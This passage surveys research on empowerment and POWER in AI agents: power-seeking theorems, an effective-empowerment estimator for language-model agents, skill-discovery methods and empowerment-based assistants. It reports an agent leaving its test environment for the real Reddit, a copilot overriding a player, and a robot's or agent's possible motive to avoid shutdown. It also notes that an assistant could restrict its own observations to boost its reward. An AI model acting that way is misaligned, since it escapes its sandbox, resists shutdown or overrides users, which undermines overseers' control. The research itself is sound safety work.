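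Empowerment and POWER can rank states differently. For example, one state might have a reliable switch that sends the agent permanently to one of two rooms, while another has an unreliable dial with 256 settings. The dial has a 20% chance of sending the agent permanently to the room the agent selected, and an 80% chance of sending it permanently to a fixed waiting room.

| State | Empowerment | POWER (independent uniform rewards) |
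|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Reliable switch, two rooms | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Unreliable dial, 256 rooms | 1.6 bits | 0.60 |

The dial's empowerment is 20% of log₂ 256, or 1.6 bits. Its POWER is 0.2 × 256/257 + 0.8 × 1/2, or about 0.60, because the agent would choose the best of 256 rooms but end up in the waiting room 80% of the time. Both figures hold for every horizon and discount factor. Empowerment keeps growing with the number of rooms, but the best available reward can never exceed 1, so adding rooms soon does little to raise POWER.

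Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment for its arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment's value depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, however long the horizon. They add that it measures only control over the final state, so it can miss control over the states along the way. They acknowledge that a version based on whole trajectories might fix both problems.

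### The objection about the prior

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose exactly one of the 259 rooms in the example gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and each room is equally likely to be the rewarded one. The switch now has POWER 2/259, or 0.008, and the dial has 52/259, or 0.20. Both distributions treat all the rooms alike, but they rank the switch and the dial in opposite orders.

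Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes the prior over rewards as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems, citing Thorstad and Tarsney for the criticism. This criticism needs some qualification, because the theorem about optimal actions holds for any distribution of rewards, even one containing a single reward function. The theorem does, however, rely on a count of relabellings that gives each one equal weight. Turner and colleagues concede that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. In the fork example, designers might always choose one of the two assignments that favour shutdown. The theorem would still be true, but every agent they built would accept being turned off.

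Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. For some goals, we can argue directly that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, without counting reward functions. For example, an agent rewarded for each parcel it delivers would miss out on reward if it were shut down, because it couldn't deliver anything while off. Such an argument seems more convincing for a particular system, though someone has to make it separately for each goal.

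A different reply extends the theorem to less idealised agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows similar tendencies in many decision procedures, optimal or not, that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to learned policies, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. This extension weakens the complaint that real agents aren't optimal more than it weakens the complaint about the prior, because the prediction is still about most parameter settings and designers do not choose settings at random.

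Oberman drops the prior. He defines one state as at least as powerful as another if its optimal value is at least as high under every utility function. He argues that all monotone measures of power, in which he includes POWER and empowerment, agree whenever this condition ranks two states. But the condition leaves many pairs unranked. The switch and the dial are one such pair, since each is better for some goals. Being on and being off are another, because the off state has the higher value under a utility function that rewards only being off. So without some weighting of goals, this definition does not support the claim that an agent loses power when someone turns it off.

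### Effective empowerment in language-model agents

Both empowerment and POWER credit an agent with the best possible use of its options. Turner and colleagues note that this can be odd: some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid the problem by measuring effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. Their quantity is the average of

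log₂ [ P(s*|s,a) / P(s*|s) ],

where s is the current state, a is the agent's next action and s* is a state it reaches a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely.

They hoped that this would track how well an agent does across many goals without anyone having to write the goals down. To support this, they adapted a theorem in which effective empowerment gives a lower bound on average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so it too depends on a prior.

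Their estimator converts text into vectors and trains two InfoNCE critics. One scores possible future observations given the current observation, and the other scores them given both the current observation and the action. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels the base rate of each future observation and leaves an estimate of the logarithm above. However, the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, errors in the two scores may not cancel, and some of the estimates are negative.

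Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate effective empowerment by counting transitions. The method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those from counting. Counting works poorly with paraphrased descriptions because it treats each wording as a new state. The new method worked well with paraphrases in the grid world, but in one comparison on the Tower of Hanoi its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. When the agents were not prompted to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and their task rewards also fell.

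A later experiment used WebArena, a benchmark of realistic tasks on copies of websites, with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Effective empowerment was strongly correlated with discounted reward on three of the four sites (0.83 to 0.94). The two had no clear relationship on the shopping site, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best simple measure of how varied the agents' behaviour was.

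Discounted reward favours agents that finish quickly. Plain success rates give a less flattering picture of the measure:

| Site | GPT-4o: empowerment | GPT-4o: tasks solved | o3: empowerment | o3: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51 bits | 14.4% | 0.38 bits | 12.2% |
| Reddit | 0.71 bits | 14.2% | 0.39 bits | 17.1% |
| Shopping administration | 0.46 bits | 14.8% | 0.36 bits | 17.0% |
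| Shopping | 0.69 bits | 12.8% | 0.55 bits | 15.0% |

GPT-4o had higher effective empowerment than o3 on every site, but o3 solved a larger share of the tasks on three of them. On those three sites, o3 took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward.

Some high empowerment values came from control that was useless for the task. In the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites, often the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts. This raised its effective empowerment by giving it access to many more states, but didn't help with the tasks. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service with software tools, Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen model. In the airline tasks, larger models had higher effective empowerment and higher rewards. In the retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, the smaller ones had higher effective empowerment because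 they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. These messages raised the measure because they depended on the agent's actions, as the position of the pushable box did.

A measure that picks up unwanted control may still be useful for monitoring, since an operator would want to know that an agent has left its test environment. Song and colleagues tried a related use by removing the automatic login from the shopping administration site, so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094. The gap was statistically significant for passwords alone but not for usernames alone, perhaps because a correct username gives no access until the password is also right. The estimator used no labels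 marking logins as important. However, logging in was part of the assigned task, so the experiment did not test whether the score can distinguish authorised from unauthorised access. The retail results also suggest that a monitor based on the score would flag some harmless nonsense.

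## Skill discovery: learning behaviours that can be told apart

Skill discovery trains an agent to learn a repertoire of behaviours for later use. The training reward is the mutual information between skill codes and the states the agent visits. Effective empowerment is a similar quantity, but it is used to score what an existing agent does.

### The guessing game

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used version called DIAYN. Training repeats five steps:

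1. Draw a skill code z at random, say one of eight, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the policy choose actions from the current state and the code.
3. Show each state to a discriminator, a model that does not see the code and assigns a probability q(z|s) to every possible code.
4. Reward the agent according to the probability the discriminator gave to the true code.
5. Update the discriminator to guess better and the policy to earn more.

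Correct guesses benefit both models, so the game is cooperative. The reward follows from Barber and Agakov's bound, with the discriminator as the decoder and H(Z) written as −E[log p(z)]:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The quantity inside the average is the agent's reward for visiting state s under skill z. With eight equally likely codes, log₂ p(z) is −3, so the reward is 2.85 bits when the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 90%, zero at one in eight (chance), and −3.64 bits at 1%.

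DIAYN's full objective is I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S), where A is the action. The last term discourages skills that differ only in their actions, because an observer can't always see such differences, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. The last two terms combine into H(A|S,Z), the randomness of each skill's actions, so the objective rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

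On simulated robots, DIAYN produced running, hopping, backflips and falling over. Some skills solved the benchmark task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. The four-legged "ant" learned many curved walks but no straight one. Eysenbach and colleagues also took the best skill for each of three tasks and trained it further on that task's reward. It learned faster than a policy that started from scratch, but this comparison leaves out the training needed to discover the skills.

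### Variational Intrinsic Control and DADS

DIAYN links the code to every state the agent visits. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) had earlier linked it only to the state where the behaviour ends, given the state where it starts. The value of this objective, I(Z;S_f|S_0), is roughly the logarithm of the number of different end states the agent can reliably reach. It is a form of empowerment in which the agent can react to events instead of fixing its action sequence in advance.

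The difference matters in a grid world they built with a safe corridor and a dangerous square. In the square, the permitted moves alternate between cells in a chessboard pattern, moves sometimes fail, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap. An agent that commits to a sequence of moves soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Ordinary empowerment is therefore low in the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. Agents that observed their position as they moved learned to reach many parts of the square.

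Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) can also learn the prior p(z), the probability of drawing each skill. Suppose one skill always leads to state 1, and two others both lead to state 2. If the agent draws all three equally often, the mutual information between skill and final state is 0.918 bits. Drawing the first skill half the time raises it to 1 bit, because the two states are then equally likely.

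A learned prior can collapse onto a few skills. Skills that are already distinctive earn more reward, so the agent draws them more often and the others get little practice. On a simulated running robot, Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills. This is a failure of optimisation rather than a consequence of the objective, since mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the skill distribution, which falls as the prior collapses. If one of eight skills takes 90% of the draws and the others share the rest equally, the limit is only 0.75 bits. DIAYN avoids the collapse by fixing a uniform prior.

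Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, tied the code to the next state given the current one. Their method, DADS, maximises I(S′;Z|S), so being in a recognisable place earns nothing unless the next movement also depends on the skill. Instead of guessing the code, a model q(s′|s,z) predicts the next state. The reward is

log [ q(s′|s,z) / ( (1/L) Σ q(s′|s,z_i) ) ],

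where the z_i are L codes drawn from a prior that the user fixes. A movement scores well if it is predictable under its own skill and unlikely under the others. The average in the denominator only approximates the true probability of the movement, so the reward loses the strict guarantee of a lower bound. In return, the agent gets a model of what each skill does, and Sharma and colleagues used it to plan sequences of skills for new tasks without further training.

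| Method | Mutual information maximised | Prior over skills | What the extra model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | skill and final state, given the initial state | learned, or fixed | the skill |
| DIAYN | skill and each state visited | fixed, uniform | the skill |
| DADS | skill and next state, given the current state | fixed by the user | the next state |

### A full bit for a small difference

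Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor that extends 100 steps in each direction. It has two equally likely skills, and the discriminator is given the exact position where the robot stops. If one skill moves the robot a single step left and the other a single step right, the stopping position always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two skills. It is still 1 bit if the skills take the robot to opposite ends of the corridor.

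Longer walks can even score lower. If the robot falls over at its starting point in 10% of its attempts at the long walk, the code can't be inferred from those attempts, and the mutual information drops to 0.9 bits, so reliable single steps score higher.

Learning the discriminator adds another bias against travel. A discriminator that has not been trained on states at the far end of the corridor might give each code a probability of one half there, so the robot would get no reward for arriving. If it gave the true code a probability of 10% instead, the reward would be −2.32 bits. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), VIC's main problem is that its reward penalises the agent for reaching states that the discriminator has not yet learned to associate with a skill.

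DIAYN includes the randomness term partly because even a slight difference can make skills distinguishable. If random actions can carry the robot up to five steps from where it was heading, the two skills must aim for points more than ten steps apart to earn the full bit of mutual information. The randomness therefore pushes the skills apart, but separating them beyond that distance adds no information.

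### What the skills are good for

Even perfectly optimised skills cover only some of the tasks an agent might later face. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later times counting for less. The distributions that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner of this polytope, and every corner is best for some reward.

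The mutual information between skills and states is the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution of all the skills. Maximising it puts probability only on policies whose state distributions are as far as possible from that average, and these lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions. Every learned skill is therefore optimal for some reward function.

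However, the number of skills is small. All skills in use must be equally far from the average. In a world with |S| states, specifying the average takes |S| − 1 numbers and the common distance takes one more. Each skill adds an equation that these numbers must satisfy, so barring coincidences there can be at most |S| different skills, and adding more codes only produces duplicates. There can be as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is up to 1,048,576 corners and at most ten skills. An agent that just picks its best skill for a new task will therefore often fall short of the optimum.

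The same paper also has a positive result about the average state distribution. Suppose a designer chooses a starting distribution ρ, and an adversary who knows ρ then chooses the reward. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*, and its total cost is

(best possible reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The first part is regret, and the second penalises the agent for moving away from its starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case total is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information, and that this total equals the maximum mutual information.

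For example, suppose an agent can divide its time among three rooms in any proportion. Each skill is to stay in one of the rooms, and the average of the three skills is to spend a third of the time in each. If the agent starts from this average, the worst the adversary can do is reward one room so heavily that the agent must stay there all the time, a change of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the agent instead started with 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the adversary would reward one of the 10% rooms, forcing a change of 3.32 bits.

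Unlike POWER, this result needs no prior over rewards. But it depends on that particular penalty for adapting, and it assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another. A real agent has to collect data and adjust its policy's parameters, and it may find even a nearby distribution hard to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues call their adaptation procedure idealised. The theorem is a reason to expect the skills to be a useful starting point, but it can't be used to predict how much training they will save.

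### METRA's distance-based objective

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) attributes the short-range behaviour to mutual information itself. Mutual information is the KL divergence between p(s,z) and p(s)p(z), so it depends on how often states and codes occur together, but not on how far apart the states are. *METRA* replaces it with the Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

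They measure how far apart two states are by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. Unlike a comparison of pixels, this measure does not depend on how a camera represents the scene. METRA learns a map φ from states to points in the space of skill codes and maximises

E[ Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z ], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of adjacent states.

The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving the total displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) in the direction z. The constraint keeps the distance between two states on the map from exceeding the number of steps between them, so the agent cannot inflate its reward by stretching the map. In the corridor, let the codes be −1 and +1 and let φ be the robot's position in steps. The single step then earns 1, the reliable long walk earns 100, and the long walk with a 10% risk of falling earns 90 on average.

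Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks, using eight random seeds. They measured coverage by running 48 sampled skills and counting the unit squares of floor visited or, in a simulated kitchen, the tasks completed. METRA had the best coverage in most comparisons. It was the only method that learned varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around with only 64 × 64 pixel images as input. It also did best on all five tests of reaching a specified goal without further training.

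Agents learn different skills when distance is measured differently. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) assign larger distances to changes that are hard to produce with the agent's current skills. The reward for easy skills shrinks during training, and their agents learned to manipulate objects as well as move around.

### The reply from mutual information

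In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success does not require abandoning mutual information. They point out that METRA enforces the limit on φ only on average, not for every pair of adjacent states. Theory then predicts an average squared step length of exactly 1 on the map, and they measured 0.9884 after 20 million training steps. With this looser constraint, METRA's method of learning φ closely approximates a contrastive lower bound, related to InfoNCE, on I(S,S′;Z), the mutual information between the code and a transition.

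The policy's reward is different. A contrastive bound has a positive term for matching a transition to its own code and a negative term for matching it to random codes. METRA's reward keeps only the positive term. Zheng and colleagues show that, up to some approximations, this amounts to maximising a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S)),

which is an information bottleneck. Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns φ directly from the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with the same displacement as METRA. They compared the two over ten random seeds:

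| Test | CSF ahead | METRA ahead | Roughly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, six environments | Robobin | Quadruped | the other four |
| Reaching goals without further training, six environments | Ant | Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen (slightly) | the other two |
| Combining skills for a new task, five tasks | Ant, several goals | Quadruped, one goal | the other three |

Their ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, are more informative about the dispute. Replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound fully preserved its coverage on the ant, so the Wasserstein distance was not essential. But when they put the negative term back into CSF's reward, so that the policy maximised the mutual information bound alone, CSF failed to discover skills. Replacing the critic, a product of the displacement and the code, with any of three other forms also badly hurt performance.

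So the reply supports using mutual information to learn the map, but it also supports METRA's objection to using mutual information alone as the reward. In both methods, the reward adds up displacement along the path, so going further earns more reward.

### Steering skills away from harm

Neither mutual information nor distance travelled captures what people want an agent to do. An agent can score well on these objectives by entering a hazardous area or by falling in a recognisable way. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and Preuss, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because this maximised diversity, although people would prefer it to run without flipping over. Several recent methods therefore add information about human preferences.

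Yang and colleagues obtain this information from foundation models, large models trained on broad data. They use the models' scores to re-weight the skill discovery reward, so that undesirable behaviour receives less. Their agents stopped flipping and rolling and avoided hazardous areas, both when they had direct access to the robot's state and when they used images. The reward depends on the foundation model's scores, so a behaviour wrongly scored as desirable would still receive its full reward.

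*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) uses a constraint instead. Its method, URSA, learns skills on a real robot, where a fall can cause damage. The user writes a cost function c(s) that is zero or negative exactly when a state is safe. A learned critic then estimates the discounted sum of future costs for each skill,

C(s,z) = E[ Σ γⁱ c(s_{t+i}) ],

and training seeks diverse skills subject to C(s,z) ≤ 0 for every one of them. A skill can't buy its way out of this limit by being more distinctive, as it might under a re-weighted reward.

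The costs the user assigns determine how strict the limit is. If safe states have a cost of 0 and falls have a cost of 5, only a skill that never falls can satisfy the limit. If safe states instead have a cost of −1, a skill that spends one step in ten on the ground has an average cost of −0.4 and satisfies the limit. The constraint also relies on the critic's estimates, which may be poor for situations the robot has rarely been in.

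Other methods use human labels to influence which differences between skills count, which gives up some of the appeal of an objective that needs no labels. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) trains a predictor on labels such as "running", "walking" and "jumping", and adds a reward for skills predicted to be relevant. It argues that labels work better than preferences between pairs of behaviours when there are many kinds of behaviour. *COLLIE* (2026) uses a small number of human labels to guide the skills without further training, aiming to avoid hazardous exploration.

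*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) balances the diversity of skills against human preferences, which it weights by α. In simulated rooms with hazards to avoid or a box to push, the method found skills that matched human values in most settings, whatever the random seed. A negative α could lead the method to discover skills contrary to human values, so the paper recommends keeping α positive.

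## Assistants rewarded for keeping a human's options open

An assistant often doesn't know what a person wants. It can infer a goal from the person's behaviour and help them pursue it, but a wrong guess may leave them worse off. An assistant rewarded for raising the person's empowerment doesn't need to guess a goal.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that guesses the person wants B and opens only that door fails if the person wanted C. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C, because also opening A or D would not let the person reach anywhere new.

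### Three channels for three laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from the laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Since robots could not reliably interpret words such as "harm", Salge and Polani proposed a channel capacity in the spirit of each law:

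| Law | Channel | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | the person's actions to the person's sensors | the robot keeps out of the person's way and removes threats |
| Obey | the person's actions to the robot's sensors | the robot stays within the person's influence and responds reliably |
| Protect itself | the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | the robot avoids breakdown |

In one simulation, a laser stops the person from passing, but the robot can block the beam unharmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, and low when the robot stands so close that it gets in the person's way. The robot needs only a model of where the person could move, not a concept of a laser or an injury.

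The second channel rewards any consistent response. A robot that always moves left when the person points right scores as well as one that follows the gesture. Salge and Polani accept this because people can learn a reliable response and use the gesture as a command.

Salge and Polani do not present the three quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour. As with a single agent's empowerment, the choice of sensors and horizon matters. For example, a robot that looks only a few seconds ahead would count a seat belt as a loss of options. If the person's empowerment took strict priority, the other two quantities would never count, because the robot can nearly always raise the person's empowerment a little further. When the three were combined in a weighted sum, a computer-game companion saved itself from an enemy while the player took minor damage, and only then rescued the player. They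 suggest this may have been in the player's interest, since the player kept a companion.

They also conjecture that a robot maximising a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon would try to preserve itself, because a broken robot can't help anyone. If they are right, an assistant rewarded for keeping someone else's options open would still have a motive to avoid being turned off, but only if the shutdown would reduce that person's options.

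### Variance in place of capacity

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human,

where R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions and c sets the weight of empowerment. They first tested the idea with a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table gives results for a person who starts in the centre of the grid, over 100 trials with random goals.

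| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the number of distinct end states | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 100% | 6.71 |

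Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. But it was slower than goal inference with a correct list of candidate goals. Du and colleagues recommend goal inference where the goal can be inferred accurately.

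The last row uses a substitute for capacity that takes less compute. The program simulates random action sequences from the current state and takes the variance of where they end. Variance can be misleading because it doesn't distinguish control from noise. If a person can choose to move one metre left or right, the variance is 1 and the capacity is 1 bit. If a gust of wind instead throws them two metres left or right whatever they do, the variance is 4 and the capacity is zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes weak noise that is the same everywhere. In trials where the person started in a corner, the substitute's errors occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

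They needed the speed for a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the player's commands. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received the variance bonus. Players agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

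The player and copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus measured the options of the pair rather than those of the player alone. Its weight also needed careful tuning. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because hovering keeps many positions within reach that landing gives up. This could prevent the craft from landing. In response, Du and colleagues propose hybrids that combine empowerment with goal inference.

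### Learning which futures depend on the person

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced random simulations with learned predictions. They also replaced capacity with effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. Their method trains three neural networks with InfoNCE. The network φ represents the current state together with the actions of both the assistant and the person, φ′ leaves out the person's action, and ψ represents a future state s⁺. The assistant's reward is

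(φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(s⁺),

where a_R is the assistant's action and a_H the person's. As in Song and colleagues' estimator, the subtraction leaves the logarithm of how much more likely the person's action has made that future state, up to a constant. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it may act now to give the person more influence later.

On the block-moving task with two blocks, this method and Du and colleagues' did about equally well. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method earned clearly more reward, and the older one did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players:

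| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. The objective rewards this because following the person's lead increases the effect of the person's action. Finishing the other pot might have been more useful.

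The method comes with the theorem that Song and colleagues later adapted. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (average reward),

where β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. Because the theorem averages over a uniform spread of rewards, it guarantees little to a person with one particular goal. Suppose someone knows exactly what they want and always takes the same best step from each state. Their action is then fixed by the state, and their effective empowerment is zero, however well the assistant serves them.

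Myers and colleagues think the main risk is perhaps that keeping a person's options open will conflict with the person's goals. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs families from having children. They also warn that an assistant might raise its reward by restricting its own observations, if it is able to, and that reversing the reward's sign would produce an assistant that disempowers people. They leave these problems open, along with the question of whom to empower. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later proved that maximising capacity can favour an interface through which the person cannot attain any of their candidate goals.

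### A coding assistant that learns where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

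Let X be the next token the programmer would write, F the text that comes later, and T the text so far. Then

I(X;F|T) = H(X|T) − H(X|F,T) ≤ H(X|T).

The left side is the programmer's effective empowerment in writing the next token, and the right side is how unpredictable that token is. When a token is nearly certain, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant may as well write it.

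To estimate the entropy, Ellis and colleagues use a single sample, −log₂ of the probability that a language model assigns to the token actually written. They call this a rough approximation. They build each training example as follows:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Go through the tokens after the cut, adding up −log₂ of their probabilities.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold η.
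4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation from the text before the cut.

Suppose the text ends with "for i in range(" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 to the next five tokens, which complete the line. Their joint probability is 0.84, or 0.25 bits. The first token inside the loop has a probability of 0.30, which brings the total to 1.99 bits. The example ends with the line if η = 0.32 (a joint probability of about 80%) and continues into the loop if η = 4 (about 6%). Because every token adds to the total, even predictable text eventually reaches the limit. At η = 0.32, the rule allows at most 22 tokens in a row that each have a probability of 99%.

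The method needs no human feedback. Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution by a language model, and kept the failed attempts. They withheld the problem statements from the model that computed the probabilities, so code that depends on the particular problem should tend to look uncertain, which is where the assistant is supposed to stop.

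### Whether predictable text is unimportant

Entropy is an upper bound on effective empowerment, so low entropy guarantees low effective empowerment. A low value of a lower bound would not guarantee this. With an imperfect language model, the entropy estimate is still an upper bound on average, because the expected value of −log₂ p under the wrong probabilities is never below the true entropy. The argument is weaker when it infers from low effective empowerment that text is not worth the programmer's effort.

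One difficulty is that the number of bits in a choice doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Suppose programmers write "<" 95% of the time at a certain point and "<=" otherwise. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, but the choice may decide whether the program works. In 95% of the training examples, "<" adds 0.07 bits to the total, so the assistant learns to fill it in. A programmer who needed "<=" then has to notice the mistake. The assistant also bases its suggestions on what is typical in the training data, so it may be confidently wrong about an unusual program.

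Unpredictable text can also be unimportant. A programmer might name a variable "total" or "result". The choice is hard to predict and carries information about the later text because the name recurs there, but it doesn't affect what the program does. The assistant may still stop and leave such choices to the programmer.

The objective also covers only the next token. It does not compare the programmer's empowerment after accepting a suggestion with what it would have been without one. People also sometimes have reasons to write predictable text themselves. A student practising loops, for example, learns little if the assistant completes every loop.

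### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulated test, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens of its own. The table gives results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, with two models as the programmer.

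| Assistant | Llama-3.3-70B: solved | Llama-3.3-70B: accepted | Gemma-3-27B: solved | Gemma-3-27B: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the stopping rule | 28.2% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| Untrained | 17.0% | 29.7% | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 15.6% | 53.7% | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 10.4% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 9.7% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 23.1% |

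Both programmers solved the most problems with the stopping rule. The Llama programmer accepted many more suggestions from the assistant limited to 10 tokens but solved fewer problems with it, so acceptance is a poor measure of help. Ellis and colleagues therefore also score each correct solution as 0.999 raised to the power (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that required reading 300 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.88. The stopping rule also scored highest on this measure.

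Its advantage also held for two assistants based on Qwen models, though with the Llama programmer the smaller one's lead was only two percentage points (21.8% against 19.8%), about one standard error. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so the test ranks the assistants but doesn't measure how much any of them helped. It also didn't include another rule for stopping when the model is uncertain. The results therefore support stopping at uncertain points rather than at a fixed length, but they don't show that empowerment explains the advantage.

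The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The baseline assistant was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this baseline and the looser threshold of η = 4 after a pilot study.

| | Stopping rule | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
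|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test of a 14-to-4 split; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The differences in acceptance and deletion were also significant, and 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete the new assistant's work less often.

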